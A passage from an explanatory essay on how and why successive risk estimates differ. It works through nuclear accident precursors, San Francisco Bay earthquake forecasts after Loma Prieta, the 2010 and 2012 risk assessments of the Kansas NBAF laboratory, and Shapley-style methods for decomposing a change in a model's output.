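In slides for its *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the NRC called this a comparatively high risk even though the emergency systems had kept working and the plant had broken no rules. The figure also depends on portable backup equipment, known as FLEX, which American plants acquired after Fukushima. In *Fukushima 10 years later*, the campaign group Beyond Nuclear quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman as saying that the probability would have been nearly 1 percent without credit for this equipment. If so, equipment acquired after one accident cut the estimated risk of a later precursor by a factor of about ten.

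The number of precursors depends on the programme's thresholds. The threshold for equipment that was out of order is an increase in core damage probability of 1 in a million. The threshold for an initiating event can be higher and differs between plants. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts a loss of outside power at South Texas as a precursor, with a core damage probability of 4 in a million. A transformer fire at Waterford had a probability of 6 in a million but did not count, because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

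The number of precursors can therefore fall without the risk falling. The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began, but Hunter found no significant trend in their total risk. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of that total. Precursors are much more common than accidents, but their total risk still depends on a few serious events, so another bad storm could change it considerably.

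Over longer periods the change is large enough to see. Figures that Wheatley and colleagues published in 2018 imply a US rate of about 2,200 core damage accidents per million reactor-years before 1980 and 60 since. Three Mile Island accounts for about half of the earlier rate. The researchers count it as a full accident but warn that this overstates the rate, since the valve that stuck open might have closed on another day. Even without Three Mile Island, the rate fell about seventeenfold.

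Wheatley and Sornette, who argued in 2015 that the literature showed plant models' estimates to be far too low, both helped produce this later estimate. They now conclude that American experience supports core damage frequencies below 100 per million, and perhaps as low as 10. This brings the two sides much closer together for recent American reactors, but not everywhere. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the estimate is about 140 per million without the events of March 2011 and about 1,350 with them, so a single earthquake and tsunami raised it almost tenfold. The conditional probabilities outside the United States are also rough, because the researchers derived them from each event's score on an international severity scale.

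The agreement in the United States is not fully independent evidence for the plant models, because analysts use those models to calculate the conditional probabilities. Operating experience shows how often accident sequences begin, but the chance that they would have continued comes from the model. If the model lacks a sequence, analysts may score its precursors too low or miss them. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models had missed 30 percent of the non-negligible precursors between 2000 and 2010.

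Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, tried to reduce both this problem and the differences between national methods. They built simplified models of the two main reactor types so that analysts could measure precursors at different plants on the same scale. They added harmful operator actions and failures that disable several systems at once, and used a database of real events to estimate how common these are. These additions cover the kind of omission that Chernobyl exposed. But the models include only faults that start inside a plant running at power, or a loss of outside electricity, so they could not have captured the full risk from a tsunami like the one at Fukushima.

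## San Francisco Bay earthquake forecasts after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake

An earthquake changes the hazard on the fault that broke and on neighbouring faults, whereas a meltdown at one reactor does not physically change the others.

In 1988 a panel convened by the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast the chance of a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay region. After the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the mountains south of San Francisco on 17 October 1989, a second panel revised the forecast in 1990. Both panels and their successors were called the Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities. The table gives their estimates of the chance of at least one large earthquake in the region over 30 years.

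| Published | Period | Magnitude | Probability | Faults included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 1988–2018 | about 7 | 0.5 | San Andreas on the San Francisco Peninsula; two segments of the Hayward |
| 1990 | 1990–2020 | about 7 or more | 0.67 | The same, plus the Rodgers Creek fault and the San Andreas north of the Peninsula |
| 1999 | 2000–2030 | 6.7 or more | 0.70 | Faults across the region, plus earthquakes away from them |
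| 2003 | 2003–2032 | 6.7 or more | 0.62 | Faults across the region |
| 2008 | 2007–2036 | 6.7 or more | 0.63 | Statewide model |
| 2015 | 2014–2043 | 6.7 or more | 0.72 | Third version of the statewide model |

The first two rows come from the USGS reports *Probabilities of Large Earthquakes Occurring in California on the San Andreas Fault* (1988) and *Probabilities of Large Earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay Region, California* (1990). The 1999 estimate, in the USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*, has a margin of ±0.1, and the 2003 estimate, in the USGS's *Summary of Main Results*, falls within that margin.

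The 1990 and 1999 forecasts match closely partly by coincidence, because they used different magnitude thresholds. Earthquakes become about ten times as common for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so lowering the threshold from 7 in 1990 to 6.7 in 1999 roughly doubles the number that count. One simple estimate in the 1990 report put the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes at 0.017 a year, or a 40 percent chance in 30 years. Doubling that rate raises the chance to 64 percent. The 1990 threshold was inexact in practice, though, because the group thought its expected magnitudes could be off by 0.3.

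### Two models of recurrence

If earthquakes occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, a new earthquake raises the estimate of that rate, just as a core melt does under the constant-rate model for reactors.

The working groups preferred a model in which an earthquake releases the strain built up on a fault segment. The chance of another rupture is then low, and it grows as the slow movement of the Earth's crust reloads the segment. To estimate the typical interval between earthquakes, the groups divided the distance the fault slipped in its last earthquake by its long-term slip rate. In 1988, for example, they used 2.5 metres of slip on the Peninsula in the great earthquake of 1906 and a rate of 16 millimetres a year, which gives an interval of 156 years.

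Real intervals vary, so the groups gave them a lognormal distribution. If F(t) is the probability that an interval is no longer than t years, and t years have passed since the last earthquake, the chance of another in the next 30 years is

P = [F(t + 30) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

The denominator allows for the fact that the segment has survived this long.

A hypothetical fault that last broke 100 years ago shows how differently two models can respond to the same earthquake. One analyst assumes that earthquakes arrive at random. She starts with a prior equivalent to one earthquake in 100 years and adds the one earthquake in the 100-year record, which gives a rate of 2/200, or 0.01 a year. A second analyst assumes that each earthquake releases accumulated strain. He uses a median interval of 100 years, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithm of the interval. The fault then breaks again.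 The first analyst raises her rate to 3/200. The second keeps his median, because the new interval was exactly 100 years, but resets the elapsed time to zero.

The second analyst also forecasts for a neighbouring fault, which has the same median interval and last broke 50 years ago. The earthquake may move this fault closer to failure or further from it, in either case by the equivalent of ten years of ordinary loading.

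| 30-year forecast | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random arrivals, fault that broke | 26% | 36% |
| Strain release, fault that broke | 49% | 0.1% |
| Strain release, neighbour pushed towards failure | 26% | 34% |
| Strain release, neighbour relieved | 26% | 19% |

Loma Prieta also moved the real forecasts in opposite directions, depending on the model. The 1990 group counted four earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in the region since 1836, including Loma Prieta. Assuming that earthquakes arrive at random, it calculated a 0.54 probability of another in the next 30 years. Without Loma Prieta, the same method gives 0.44. Under the strain-release model, the probability for the southern Santa Cruz Mountains segment, which broke in the earthquake, fell from 0.3 to less than 0.01.

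The strain-release forecast falls more sharply if the analysts think earthquakes are more regular. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time between earthquakes is near 1, the time since the last earthquake hardly matters and the two models nearly agree. Both groups used 0.21 for the natural variation, based on a study of faults around the Pacific, and then widened the distribution to allow for errors in the slip and the slip rate.

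### From 0.5 to 0.67

The strain on the broken segment had been released, but the published regional forecast went up. The segment probabilities show why.

| Fault segment | 1988 | 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Andreas, San Francisco Peninsula | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Hayward, northern | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Hayward, southern | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Rodgers Creek | not assessed | 0.22 |
| San Andreas, North Coast | under 0.1, not in the total | 0.02 |
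| San Andreas, southern Santa Cruz Mountains | 0.3, not in the total | under 0.01, not in the total |

The groups calculated the regional total by multiplying the probabilities that each segment would not rupture and subtracting the product from 1. This gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49 for 1988 and 0.67 for 1990. The 1988 group left the Santa Cruz Mountains segment out of its total because it had little confidence in the estimate and expected an earthquake smaller than magnitude 7. The later drop in that segment's probability, the largest for any segment, therefore did not affect the published total.

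The segment figures also allow a rough reconciliation of the two totals.

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Period starts two years later | +1 |
| Revised inputs, almost all for the Hayward fault | +6 |
| Stress from Loma Prieta on the Peninsula | +2 |
| North Coast segment counted | +1 |
| Rodgers Creek fault added | +9 |

The items add up to one point too many because of rounding, and the 1988 segment figures have only one digit, so the second row could easily be wrong by a few points. The size of each item also depends on the order, and Rodgers Creek would have added 11 points if it had come first. Still, the result fits USGS's explanation that about half of the rise came from Rodgers Creek and most of the rest from faster slip rates.

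The effect of the later start can be estimated from a calculation by the 1988 group, which applied its model to earlier dates. The 30-year probability for the same segments rose from 0.2 in 1920 to 0.5 in 1988, an average of a little under half a percentage point a year. Shifting the period by two years therefore had little effect, but over several decades without an earthquake the shift alone can more than double a forecast.

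The group revised its Hayward fault estimates because of new data unrelated to Loma Prieta. New trenches near Union City and measurements of surface movement led it to raise its estimate of the slip rate from 7.5 to 9 millimetres a year. The surface of the fault creeps by 5 or 6 millimetres a year without earthquakes, and if the whole fault crept like that it would store little strain. The group assumed that the fault was locked at depth, mainly because other creeping faults in California had produced earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7. It conceded that more data could substantially raise or lower the Hayward estimates.

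Loma Prieta affected the Peninsula forecast in several ways that largely cancelled out. The 1990 group redrew the segment boundaries to match the 1989 rupture, which left a shorter Peninsula segment that had slipped further in 1906 and so needed longer to build up enough strain to rupture again. With the 1988 slip rate, its probability would have been only about 0.05. But Loma Prieta came 83 years after the 1906 earthquake, whereas the 1988 inputs implied an interval of 125 years. This suggested that strain built up on the San Andreas faster than the 1988 group had thought. In one of its three calculations, the 1990 group combined the observed 83 years with a prior estimate of 132 and got 96. The faster buildup raised the segment's probability back to about 0.20.

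The last step, to 0.23, accounted for the stress that Loma Prieta had added. Computer models suggested that this stress had brought the Peninsula about ten years closer to its next earthquake. For the stretch right beside the rupture, the estimate was 25 to 30 years, with large uncertainties, while the effect on the Hayward fault was negligible. The group was not sure that the added stress mattered, so it gave weight to calculations with and without the stress.

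The estimated hazard on the original faults either fell or stayed about the same, depending on which magnitudes are counted. If the 1988 total had included the segment that later broke, it would have been about 0.64. The 1990 probabilities for the same faults combine to 0.57. However, the 1988 group had expected an earthquake of only about magnitude 6.5 on that segment, and if earthquakes of that size on the Peninsula are also counted in 1990, the total is 0.65. Both comparisons treat the segments as independent, although in 1988 the Santa Cruz Mountains segment was part of the longer Peninsula one. The published rise from 0.5 to 0.67 therefore comes mostly from differences in which faults and magnitudes the groups counted, together with new information about the Hayward fault.

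### Had the 1988 group predicted the earthquake?

The 1988 group gave the southern Santa Cruz Mountains the highest probability of any segment in the Bay region, and an earthquake happened there within two years. But the group had also given that estimate its lowest reliability grade, E, meaning it was only slightly better than one that assumed earthquakes occur at random times.

The earthquake also matched the forecast only partly. The rupture was about as long as the segment, but its centre lay about 15 kilometres farther north, so half of it was on ground the 1988 group had assigned to the Peninsula. Harris (1998), in *The Loma Prieta, California, Earthquake of October 17, 1989*, reviewed more than 20 forecasts for the area. Several covered the right magnitude, but most had expected the two sides of the fault to slide past each other horizontally. In 1989 one side also moved up over the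 other, and the rupture was much deeper than expected.

Some seismologists argue that nobody foresaw the Loma Prieta earthquake, because it was a different kind of earthquake from the one in 1906, on which many forecasts relied. Harris replies in the journal article *Forecasts of the 1989 Loma Prieta, California, Earthquake* that the 1989 earthquake seems to have released much of the horizontal strain stored since 1906, and that some forecasts did not depend on the 1906 earthquake.

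The 1990 group would count each of its own forecasts as a success if more than half of the segment broke. The 1988 forecast narrowly passes that test, since about 20 of the segment's 35 kilometres broke. The group also tested the timing. With the 1988 median interval of 125 years, the chance of an interval as short as 83.5 years was about 13 percent, which is unremarkable. With the 156 years assumed for the Peninsula, the chance was about 4 percent, which is a borderline failure.

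Even a clearly successful forecast of Loma Prieta would have been little evidence for the strain-release model. USGS notes that the strain-release and random models give roughly the same chance of an earthquake when about two thirds of the median interval has passed, however regular earthquakes are. Loma Prieta came after 83.5 of an expected 125 years, almost exactly two thirds, so it supports the forecast's choice of location more than its theory of timing.

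### What does a probability of 0.7 mean?

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raised a more basic objection to the 1999 forecast. According to Minimally Sufficient's *What is the Chance of an Earthquake* (2018), a reading group's post about their paper, their central question is what "0.7 ± 0.1" means.

"What Is the Chance of an Earthquake?" (Freedman and Stark, 2003) argues that no standard interpretation of probability fits the U.S. Geological Survey's 1999 forecast, which gave a 0.7 chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the Bay Area between 2000 and 2030. The forecast is hard to read as a long-run frequency because those years happen only once. It is also hard to read as a degree of belief, because it combined geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, physical models and simulations, and it is not obvious whose belief that would be. The paper concludes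 that the 0.7 is a property of the model, and that whether it also describes the Earth depends on unverified assumptions. It considers the margin of error as doubtful as the estimate.

The forecasters had already faced a related objection in 1990. The geophysicist James Savage wanted them to publish the whole range of probabilities that their uncertain inputs allowed, since a wide range would show that the central estimate was unreliable. For the northern Hayward segment, for example, the estimated probability was 0.28, but the middle half of the distribution ran from 0.06 to 0.46.

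The group published these ranges and advised readers to use them with caution. It replied that 0.28 already accounted for every possible recurrence interval, weighted by likelihood, and that decision theory requires this. It also pointed out that the range widens as the assumed natural variation in the intervals shrinks. If earthquakes were perfectly regular and only the interval were unknown, the true probability would be close to 0 or 1 and the range would be at its widest, but the average would barely change. The group preferred letter grades and told readers to ignore differences of less than 0.1.

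This answers Savage's objection better than Freedman and Stark's, because it shows how to average over uncertainty within a model but does not establish that the model is right. As a partial check, the 1990 group also calculated the regional probability by assuming that earthquakes occur at random times, and got 0.40, 0.54 or 0.72 depending on which record it used. These differences are large enough to change insurance premiums, though probably not a homeowner's decision about whether to brace a chimney.

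The degree-of-belief reading also seems more workable than Freedman and Stark allow, at least for 1990. Where the data on the San Andreas supported several interpretations, the group's members voted on how to weight them and averaged the votes. The result is the considered opinion of twelve named scientists on a given date. This helps explain how the forecast could rise from 0.5 to 0.67 without the ground becoming more dangerous, but it also makes the forecast hard to refute. No magnitude 7 earthquake struck the Bay region between 1990 and 2020, and the group had given that outcome a probability of 0.33.

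## The Kansas animal disease laboratory, assessed in 2010 and 2012

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) is a US government laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, for research on dangerous livestock diseases. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed its risks in 2010 and again in 2012. Construction of the laboratory had not begun, so the analysts could not have learned from an accident there between the two assessments. Yet the estimated chance of foot-and-mouth disease escaping over the laboratory's 50-year life fell from nearly 70 percent to 0.11 percent.

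The United States has been free of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929, and the 2010 assessment estimated that an outbreak would cost $9 billion to $50 billion. Congress ordered both assessments and had the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, review them. It also barred DHS from committing construction money until each review was complete, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The 2010 committee's conclusions are in the National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, and the 2012 committee's are in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*.

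### What the two figures measure

DHS estimated the risks of separate scenarios, and the 2010 committee combined those estimates over 50 years to get the 70 percent chance of an escape followed by an outbreak. DHS had called the overall risk "extremely low" compared with the risk of the disease arriving from elsewhere. The committee rejected that comparison because DHS had never estimated the risk from elsewhere.

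| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance over 50 years | nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | about 1 in 42 | about 1 in 46,000 |
| Events behind the figure | two worst scenarios | 142 events |
| Largest contributors | contaminated objects; workers without respiratory protection | earthquakes and tornadoes |

The third row follows the 2012 committee. The 2010 committee referred more loosely to all escape pathways and scenarios, which would make little difference if the two worst scenarios dominated the total. The two percentages may also measure slightly different outcomes. The 70 percent is the chance of a release that infects animals outside the laboratory, while the council has described the 0.11 percent both as the chance of such an infection and as the chance of a release. Neither assessment covers terrorism or other malicious acts.

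The 50-year probabilities differ by a factor of about 640, and the yearly rates by a factor of about 1,100. The rates are the better comparison because a probability can't rise above 100 percent, however high the rate.

Even that understates the disagreement about everyday operations. In KCUR's *Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release* (2012), Ron Trewyn, a vice president of Kansas State University, said that excluding tornadoes and earthquakes lowered the new figure to 0.008 percent, which is equivalent to about 1 in 600,000 a year. Both scenarios behind the 70 percent were operational, so the estimated rate for roughly the same scope fell about 15,000-fold. DHS concluded in 2012 that natural hazards were about 20 times more likely than operational pathways to cause a release, which implies an even larger fall.

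### How modest reductions multiply

A virus can leave a laboratory in the air, in liquid or solid waste, on contaminated objects such as clothing and tools (fomites), or in the airways of a worker who has inhaled it. The 2010 assessment named human error as the most likely cause of a release and fomites as the most likely route, and the 2010 committee agreed on both points.

For the 2012 assessment, analysts used event trees, multiplied the probabilities along each path as if the failures were independent, and combined the results for the 142 events.

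A hypothetical five-step chain shows how sensitive such a product is to its inputs. Each input in the second column is a quarter of its value in the first.

| Step | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker leaves an animal room carrying virus, times per year | 10 | 2.5 |
| Shower fails to remove it | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Change of clothing fails to remove it | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Worker meets livestock while the virus survives | 0.3 | 0.075 |
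| An animal becomes infected | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Infections per year | 0.024 | 0.000023 |
| Chance of at least one in 50 years | 70% | 0.12% |

Five reductions by a factor of four multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024. An analyst could defend any one of them as a matter of judgement, yet together they reproduce almost the whole difference between the published figures. The 2012 committee warned that some inputs might be too low by a factor of 10 or 100, and that several such errors in sequence would shift the result by many orders of magnitude.

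A common cause failure breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that a fifth of the shower failures in the second version have a cause, such as an emergency evacuation, that also defeats the change of clothing. The chance that both fail is then

0.025 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.006,

instead of 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125. The risk is nearly five times higher, or 0.56 percent over 50 years. In the first version, the same shared cause would raise the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.8. The safer analysts believe each barrier to be, the more they underestimate the risk by ignoring what the barriers have in common.

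### Design changes and changed assumptions

DHS attributed the lower figure to design changes, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, a Kansas newspaper. The 2010 design omitted backup high-efficiency air filters for reasons of practicality and cost, and that year's committee objected. By 2012 the plans were 65 percent complete. The 2012 committee found in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* that the new plans had dealt with the design issues raised two years earlier.

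However, these improvements do not explain most of the fall well. Backup filters clean the air, but the 70 percent came from contaminated objects and people. The designers had also strengthened the building against tornadoes, but the 2012 committee found that the assessment of natural hazards did not reflect this, so the change cannot have lowered the estimate. The committee accepted that the better plans might explain some of the reduction, and said the rest of its concern came from the assumptions.

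Human error was the most important of these. In at least one pathway, DHS assumed, with little justification, that NBAF's workers would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories. The committee also thought DHS had underestimated how much infectious material would be available to escape, and had left out some of the ways human error could cause a release.

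Better detection does not explain the fall either, because it mainly affects what happens after an escape. The 2012 assessment assumed that surveillance, vaccines and emergency plans would be much better by the time the laboratory opened, which DHS then expected in 2020. Without these improvements, an outbreak would spread further and cost more, but the chance of the first infection would stay about the same. The 2010 assessment also made an optimistic assumption about outbreak response, that officials could cull 120 to 720 herds a day, which the 2010 committee did not believe.

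The design, inputs and method all changed between the two NBAF assessments. To tell how much of the fall in estimated risk came from the new design and how much from the new assumptions, DHS would need to run the 2012 model on the 2010 design. At Zion, where an assessment also prompted improvements, the contractor could isolate the effect of those improvements because it kept the method fixed.

### The reviewers' verdicts

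The 2010 committee accepted many of DHS's general conclusions, including that the virus was more likely to infect cattle near the site than to travel far on the wind. But it thought the true risk could well be higher than 70 percent, because DHS had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air and loads the filters. DHS had also overlooked the veterinary clinics next door, which treat large numbers of sick and susceptible animals.

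The 2012 committee called the second assessment a substantial improvement. It approved of the general approach and most of the conceptual models, and considered the building plans sound. It nevertheless judged the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks. Apart from the assumptions about human error and independence, it objected that DHS had quantified chance variation but not its lack of knowledge about the inputs, which made the results look more precise than they were. For the highest-security area, DHS had considered only the special risks of handling large animals, in effect treating all other work there as safe.

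The committee also thought that DHS had set some risks too high. For earthquakes, the analysts used a slow type of shaking that matters less to a low building, which inflated the estimated frequency by perhaps a factor of 20. They also underestimated the structure's strength. For tornadoes, they assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus.

These errors could cancel out in the total and still lead to poor spending decisions. If earthquakes and tornadoes contributed nothing and the operational risk were 14 times DHS's estimate, the total would still be 0.11 percent. But an owner who believed the published ranking would spend money on stronger walls, even though the risk would come from mistakes by staff.

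The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, which infected nearby farms, offers a rough check on the estimates. If every such laboratory had a risk of 1 in 46,000 a year, twenty of them operating for 50 years would have only a 2 percent chance of even one escape. Pirbright was an older site, so its record does not transfer directly to a new building in Kansas. The 2012 committee noted that too few comparable laboratories exist to test the estimates properly. Still, it found such low risks inconsistent with most modern, complex industrial systems, and the Pirbright escape supports its doubts.

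### An assessor with a stake in the answer

DHS wanted to build the laboratory, and the first assessment had endangered the project. Kansas had committed $105 million in bonding authority. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that Senator Pat Roberts thought the second assessment should be enough to release about $50 million for construction. Trewyn, who publicised the 0.008 percent figure, worked for the university whose campus adjoins the site.

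None of this shows that anyone acted in bad faith. Congress required DHS to redo the assessment, and the 2010 committee had described the first version as one step in an iterative process. DHS later presented the two assessments on its website as an "iterative risk assessment process". That description is reasonable, but it does not address the 2012 committee's objections to the inputs.

Honest analysts can still produce a one-sided result. When a high risk estimate threatens a project, its sponsor has a stronger reason to look for assumptions that were too cautious than for ones that were too optimistic. Even if each correction is justified, the revised estimate will be too low if nobody has looked as hard for corrections that would raise it.

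The evidence on whether this happened at NBAF is mixed. The 2012 committee found that DHS had at times chosen the inputs that gave the lowest risk, although other data gave a higher one, and had described optimistic values as conservative. But DHS also overstated the risk from earthquakes and tornadoes, which made up most of its total, and analysts simply trying to minimise the figure would have lowered those estimates first. The alarming 70 percent also came from DHS's own estimates, although the reviewers calculated the cumulative figure.

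Whatever DHS's motives, a low estimate from an interested party can be good evidence if outsiders can reproduce it. The committee often could not, because DHS had presented its methods and data unevenly and sometimes gave conflicting values for the same input. Accepting the 0.11 percent figure therefore depends heavily on trusting DHS's judgement. Returning to the 70 percent figure would not solve the problem, because it also rested on assumptions that its reviewers had criticised. The reviews support the conclusion that the operational risk was probably higher than DHS estimated in 2012, but nobody had established by how much.

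### The laboratory since 2012

DHS built the laboratory for $1.25 billion and transferred it to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in February 2024. Later reviews have examined whether the building works as intended rather than how often virus would escape. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) describes two of these reviews.

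In July 2023 DHS reported that it had finished commissioning, the process of testing that a building's systems perform as designed. That October, an outside review for USDA found that the design and construction had no major exceptions but that the contractors had not carried out some of the required commissioning tasks. It listed 5 failures, 117 inconclusive items and 57 missing ones. The Inspector General concluded in July 2026 that DHS had not properly configured or commissioned the laboratory for high-security animal research.

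By September 2025 a USDA contractor had listed 115 findings. Sixteen were high priority, including problems with room seals, air pressure and the continuity of the air supply. Most of the 115 applied to more than one place in the building, and many to hundreds. Engineers found these faults before any dangerous virus arrived, which is the purpose of commissioning, so they are not evidence of a past or present release risk. They are relevant to the assumption that barriers fail independently, because a fault repeated throughout a building can weaken many barriers at once.

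As of July 2026 the laboratory operated only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, for agents of minimal and moderate hazard. USDA expects to have the level 3 laboratory operating by the end of 2026, according to *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says* (Chilson, 2026). But in its response published by the USDA Office of Inspector General, USDA promises only the commissioning documents by then, and the repairs by spring 2027. The Inspector General also expects federal registration in spring 2027. Level 4, the highest, had no opening date. Without registration the laboratory may not handle foot-and-mouth virus, so the 50 years covered by both estimates have not begun.

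## How to compare two assessments that do not overlap

Running a later model on an earlier design, as DHS would have to do for its Kansas laboratory, is one step in a procedure that suits most pairs of assessments:

1. Convert both figures to the same outcome and the same unit of exposure, and list the hazards each one covers.
2. Remove from each total whatever the other leaves out.
3. Run the new model on the old system, if a description of the old system survives.
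4. Change the inputs from their old values to their new ones, one at a time.
5. Compare any difference that remains with the difference two competent teams might produce for an unchanged system.

The order of the steps matters because a difference in scope missed at the second step can be mistaken for a change in the system at the third, or for a disagreement between teams at the fifth.

### Matching outcome, exposure and scope

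Two figures may cover different lengths of time. If the rate is constant, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly rate of

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T.

The 1990 forecast for San Francisco Bay, a probability of 0.67 over 30 years, converts to an average rate of 0.037 a year. The forecasters did not think the rate was constant, so this average could mislead someone who wanted the chance for next year.

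Choosing the unit of exposure requires some knowledge of the hazard. A longer flight does not make the launch more dangerous, but it gives orbital debris more time to hit the vehicle. NASA's 2006 Shuttle model assumed a flight of nine days, and its 2009 model assumed 11.4 days. Hamlin and colleagues write that the new flight length is consistent with the one assumed in the debris calculation, so the 2006 debris risk may already reflect the longer flight. If it does, multiplying that risk by 11.4/9 would raise it from 31 to 40 losses per 10,000 flights but count the extra time twice.

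Both figures should also be the same kind of average. The Reactor Safety Study published medians but no means, so the NRC had to construct distributions for it before comparing it with NUREG-1150. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(s²/2),

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

To remove a hazard that only one assessment covers, analysts can subtract its mean from the mean total. The same subtraction does not work for medians or percentiles. If two independent hazards have the same lognormal distribution, with a median of 10 accidents per million years, the median of their sum is more than 20, because either hazard might be much larger than its median.

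A comparison of individual items also needs matching categories. The NRC explains that older PRAs usually grouped accident sequences by initiating event, such as a small leak, while later ones used categories such as station blackout. It adds that no grouping is mathematically unique. Analysts should therefore regroup the sequences into the same categories before concluding that one kind of accident has become more important.

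### Two models and two systems

Once the scopes match, analysts can apply either the old or the new model to either the old or the new system, which gives four figures. In the small system, the accident raised the estimated chance of barrier failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25, and the repair then removed three quarters of the failures. The table gives accidents per year, leaving out any change in the hazard.

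| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Repaired system | 0.00025 | 0.001 |

The two teams published the top left and bottom right figures, which are equal. If we compare them through the top right figure, analysts learned from the accident that the risk was 0.003 higher than they had thought, and the repair then lowered it by 0.003. If we go through the bottom left figure instead, the repair lowers the risk by only 0.00075, because the old model overestimates how well the barrier worked before the repair.

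The path through the top right is better if the new model is more accurate, because the repair acted on the barrier as it really was. Retrospective recalculations, such as NASA's for the early Shuttle flights, are useful for this reason. But a newer model isn't always more accurate. Reviewers thought some of the 2012 inputs for the Kansas laboratory were too optimistic, so running the 2012 model on the 2010 design would have given an estimate of the design's effect only as reliable as those inputs. Filling in all four cells would show whether the conclusion depends on which model is used.

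When nobody can rerun the full model, analysts can start with the new total and put back the old value of each changed item by hand, as in the rough calculations for Surry and the Shuttle. This works best when only a few items changed.

### How the order of changes affects the explanation

Even within one model, the effect of changing an input depends on what else has already changed. Suppose the frequency of the small system's initiating event rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, while a better barrier cuts the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.002. The accident rate falls by 0.0006 a year, from 0.001 to 0.0004. To explain this fall, an analyst has to change one input before the other.

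| Order | Effect of the initiating event | Effect of the barrier | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating event changes first | +0.0010 | −0.0016 | −0.0006 |
| Barrier changes first | +0.0002 | −0.0008 | −0.0006 |
| Average of both orders | +0.0006 | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

With the old barrier, each extra initiating event has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident. With the new barrier, the chance is 0.2 percent, so the same increase in initiating events adds a fifth as much risk. Both orders are valid, so two analysts who choose different orders could report effects that differ by a factor of five for the initiating event and two for the barrier.

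The last row uses the Shapley method from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) applies it to measures such as income inequality. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) define a version for a change in a model's output, which is the problem here.

For more than two inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Let S be a set of inputs that have already moved to their new values, k the number of inputs in S, n the total number of inputs and f(S) the resulting risk. The share of input j is

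C(j) = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)],

summed over every set S that does not contain j. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and both cases have a weight of one half.

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that no other method combines. The shares add up to the whole change, they do not depend on the order in which the inputs are changed, and an input that never affects the result gets a share of zero. The method is also linear, so because a PRA's total is a sum, analysts can divide the change in each accident sequence separately and then add up each input's shares.

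Analysts could also work in ratios. The initiating event doubled and the barrier's chance of failure fell to a fifth, so the accident rate was multiplied by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, whichever change came first. But this works only when the accident rate is a single product. If the total also includes an unrelated sequence of 0.0005 accidents a year, doubling the initiating event multiplies the total by 1.67 when it comes first and by 1.29 when it comes second.

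The Shapley method needs a result for every combination of old and new inputs, so large models require a lot of computation. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping inputs that change together. A PRA might have four groups (plant changes, component data, human error and hazard curves), which would need only 16 runs.

Borgonovo (2010) offers a way to see how much the inputs interact that needs less computation. An earlier draft, *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009), describes the procedure. Analysts start from the old values and change each input alone to its new value, putting it back before changing the next. They then start from the new values and return each input alone to its old value. In the small system, the forward runs give +0.001 for the initiating event and −0.0008 for the barrier.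 These add up to +0.0002, but the risk fell by 0.0006. The difference of −0.0008 is the interaction between the two inputs.

The backward runs give +0.0002 and −0.0016, which already include the interaction. Subtracting the forward effect from the backward effect leaves −0.0008 for each input. Both differences are the same interaction, so it counts only once. This method needs 62 runs for a model with 30 inputs, while calculating every interaction separately would need more than a billion.

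Borgonovo tried the method on a model of a large loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, a US research reactor. The change in core damage frequency depended mainly on interactions between inputs, and including them significantly changed the ranking of inputs. *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems* (Borgonovo, 2011) reports a similar problem with a NASA model for space missions, where managers who ignored interactions could focus on the wrong components.

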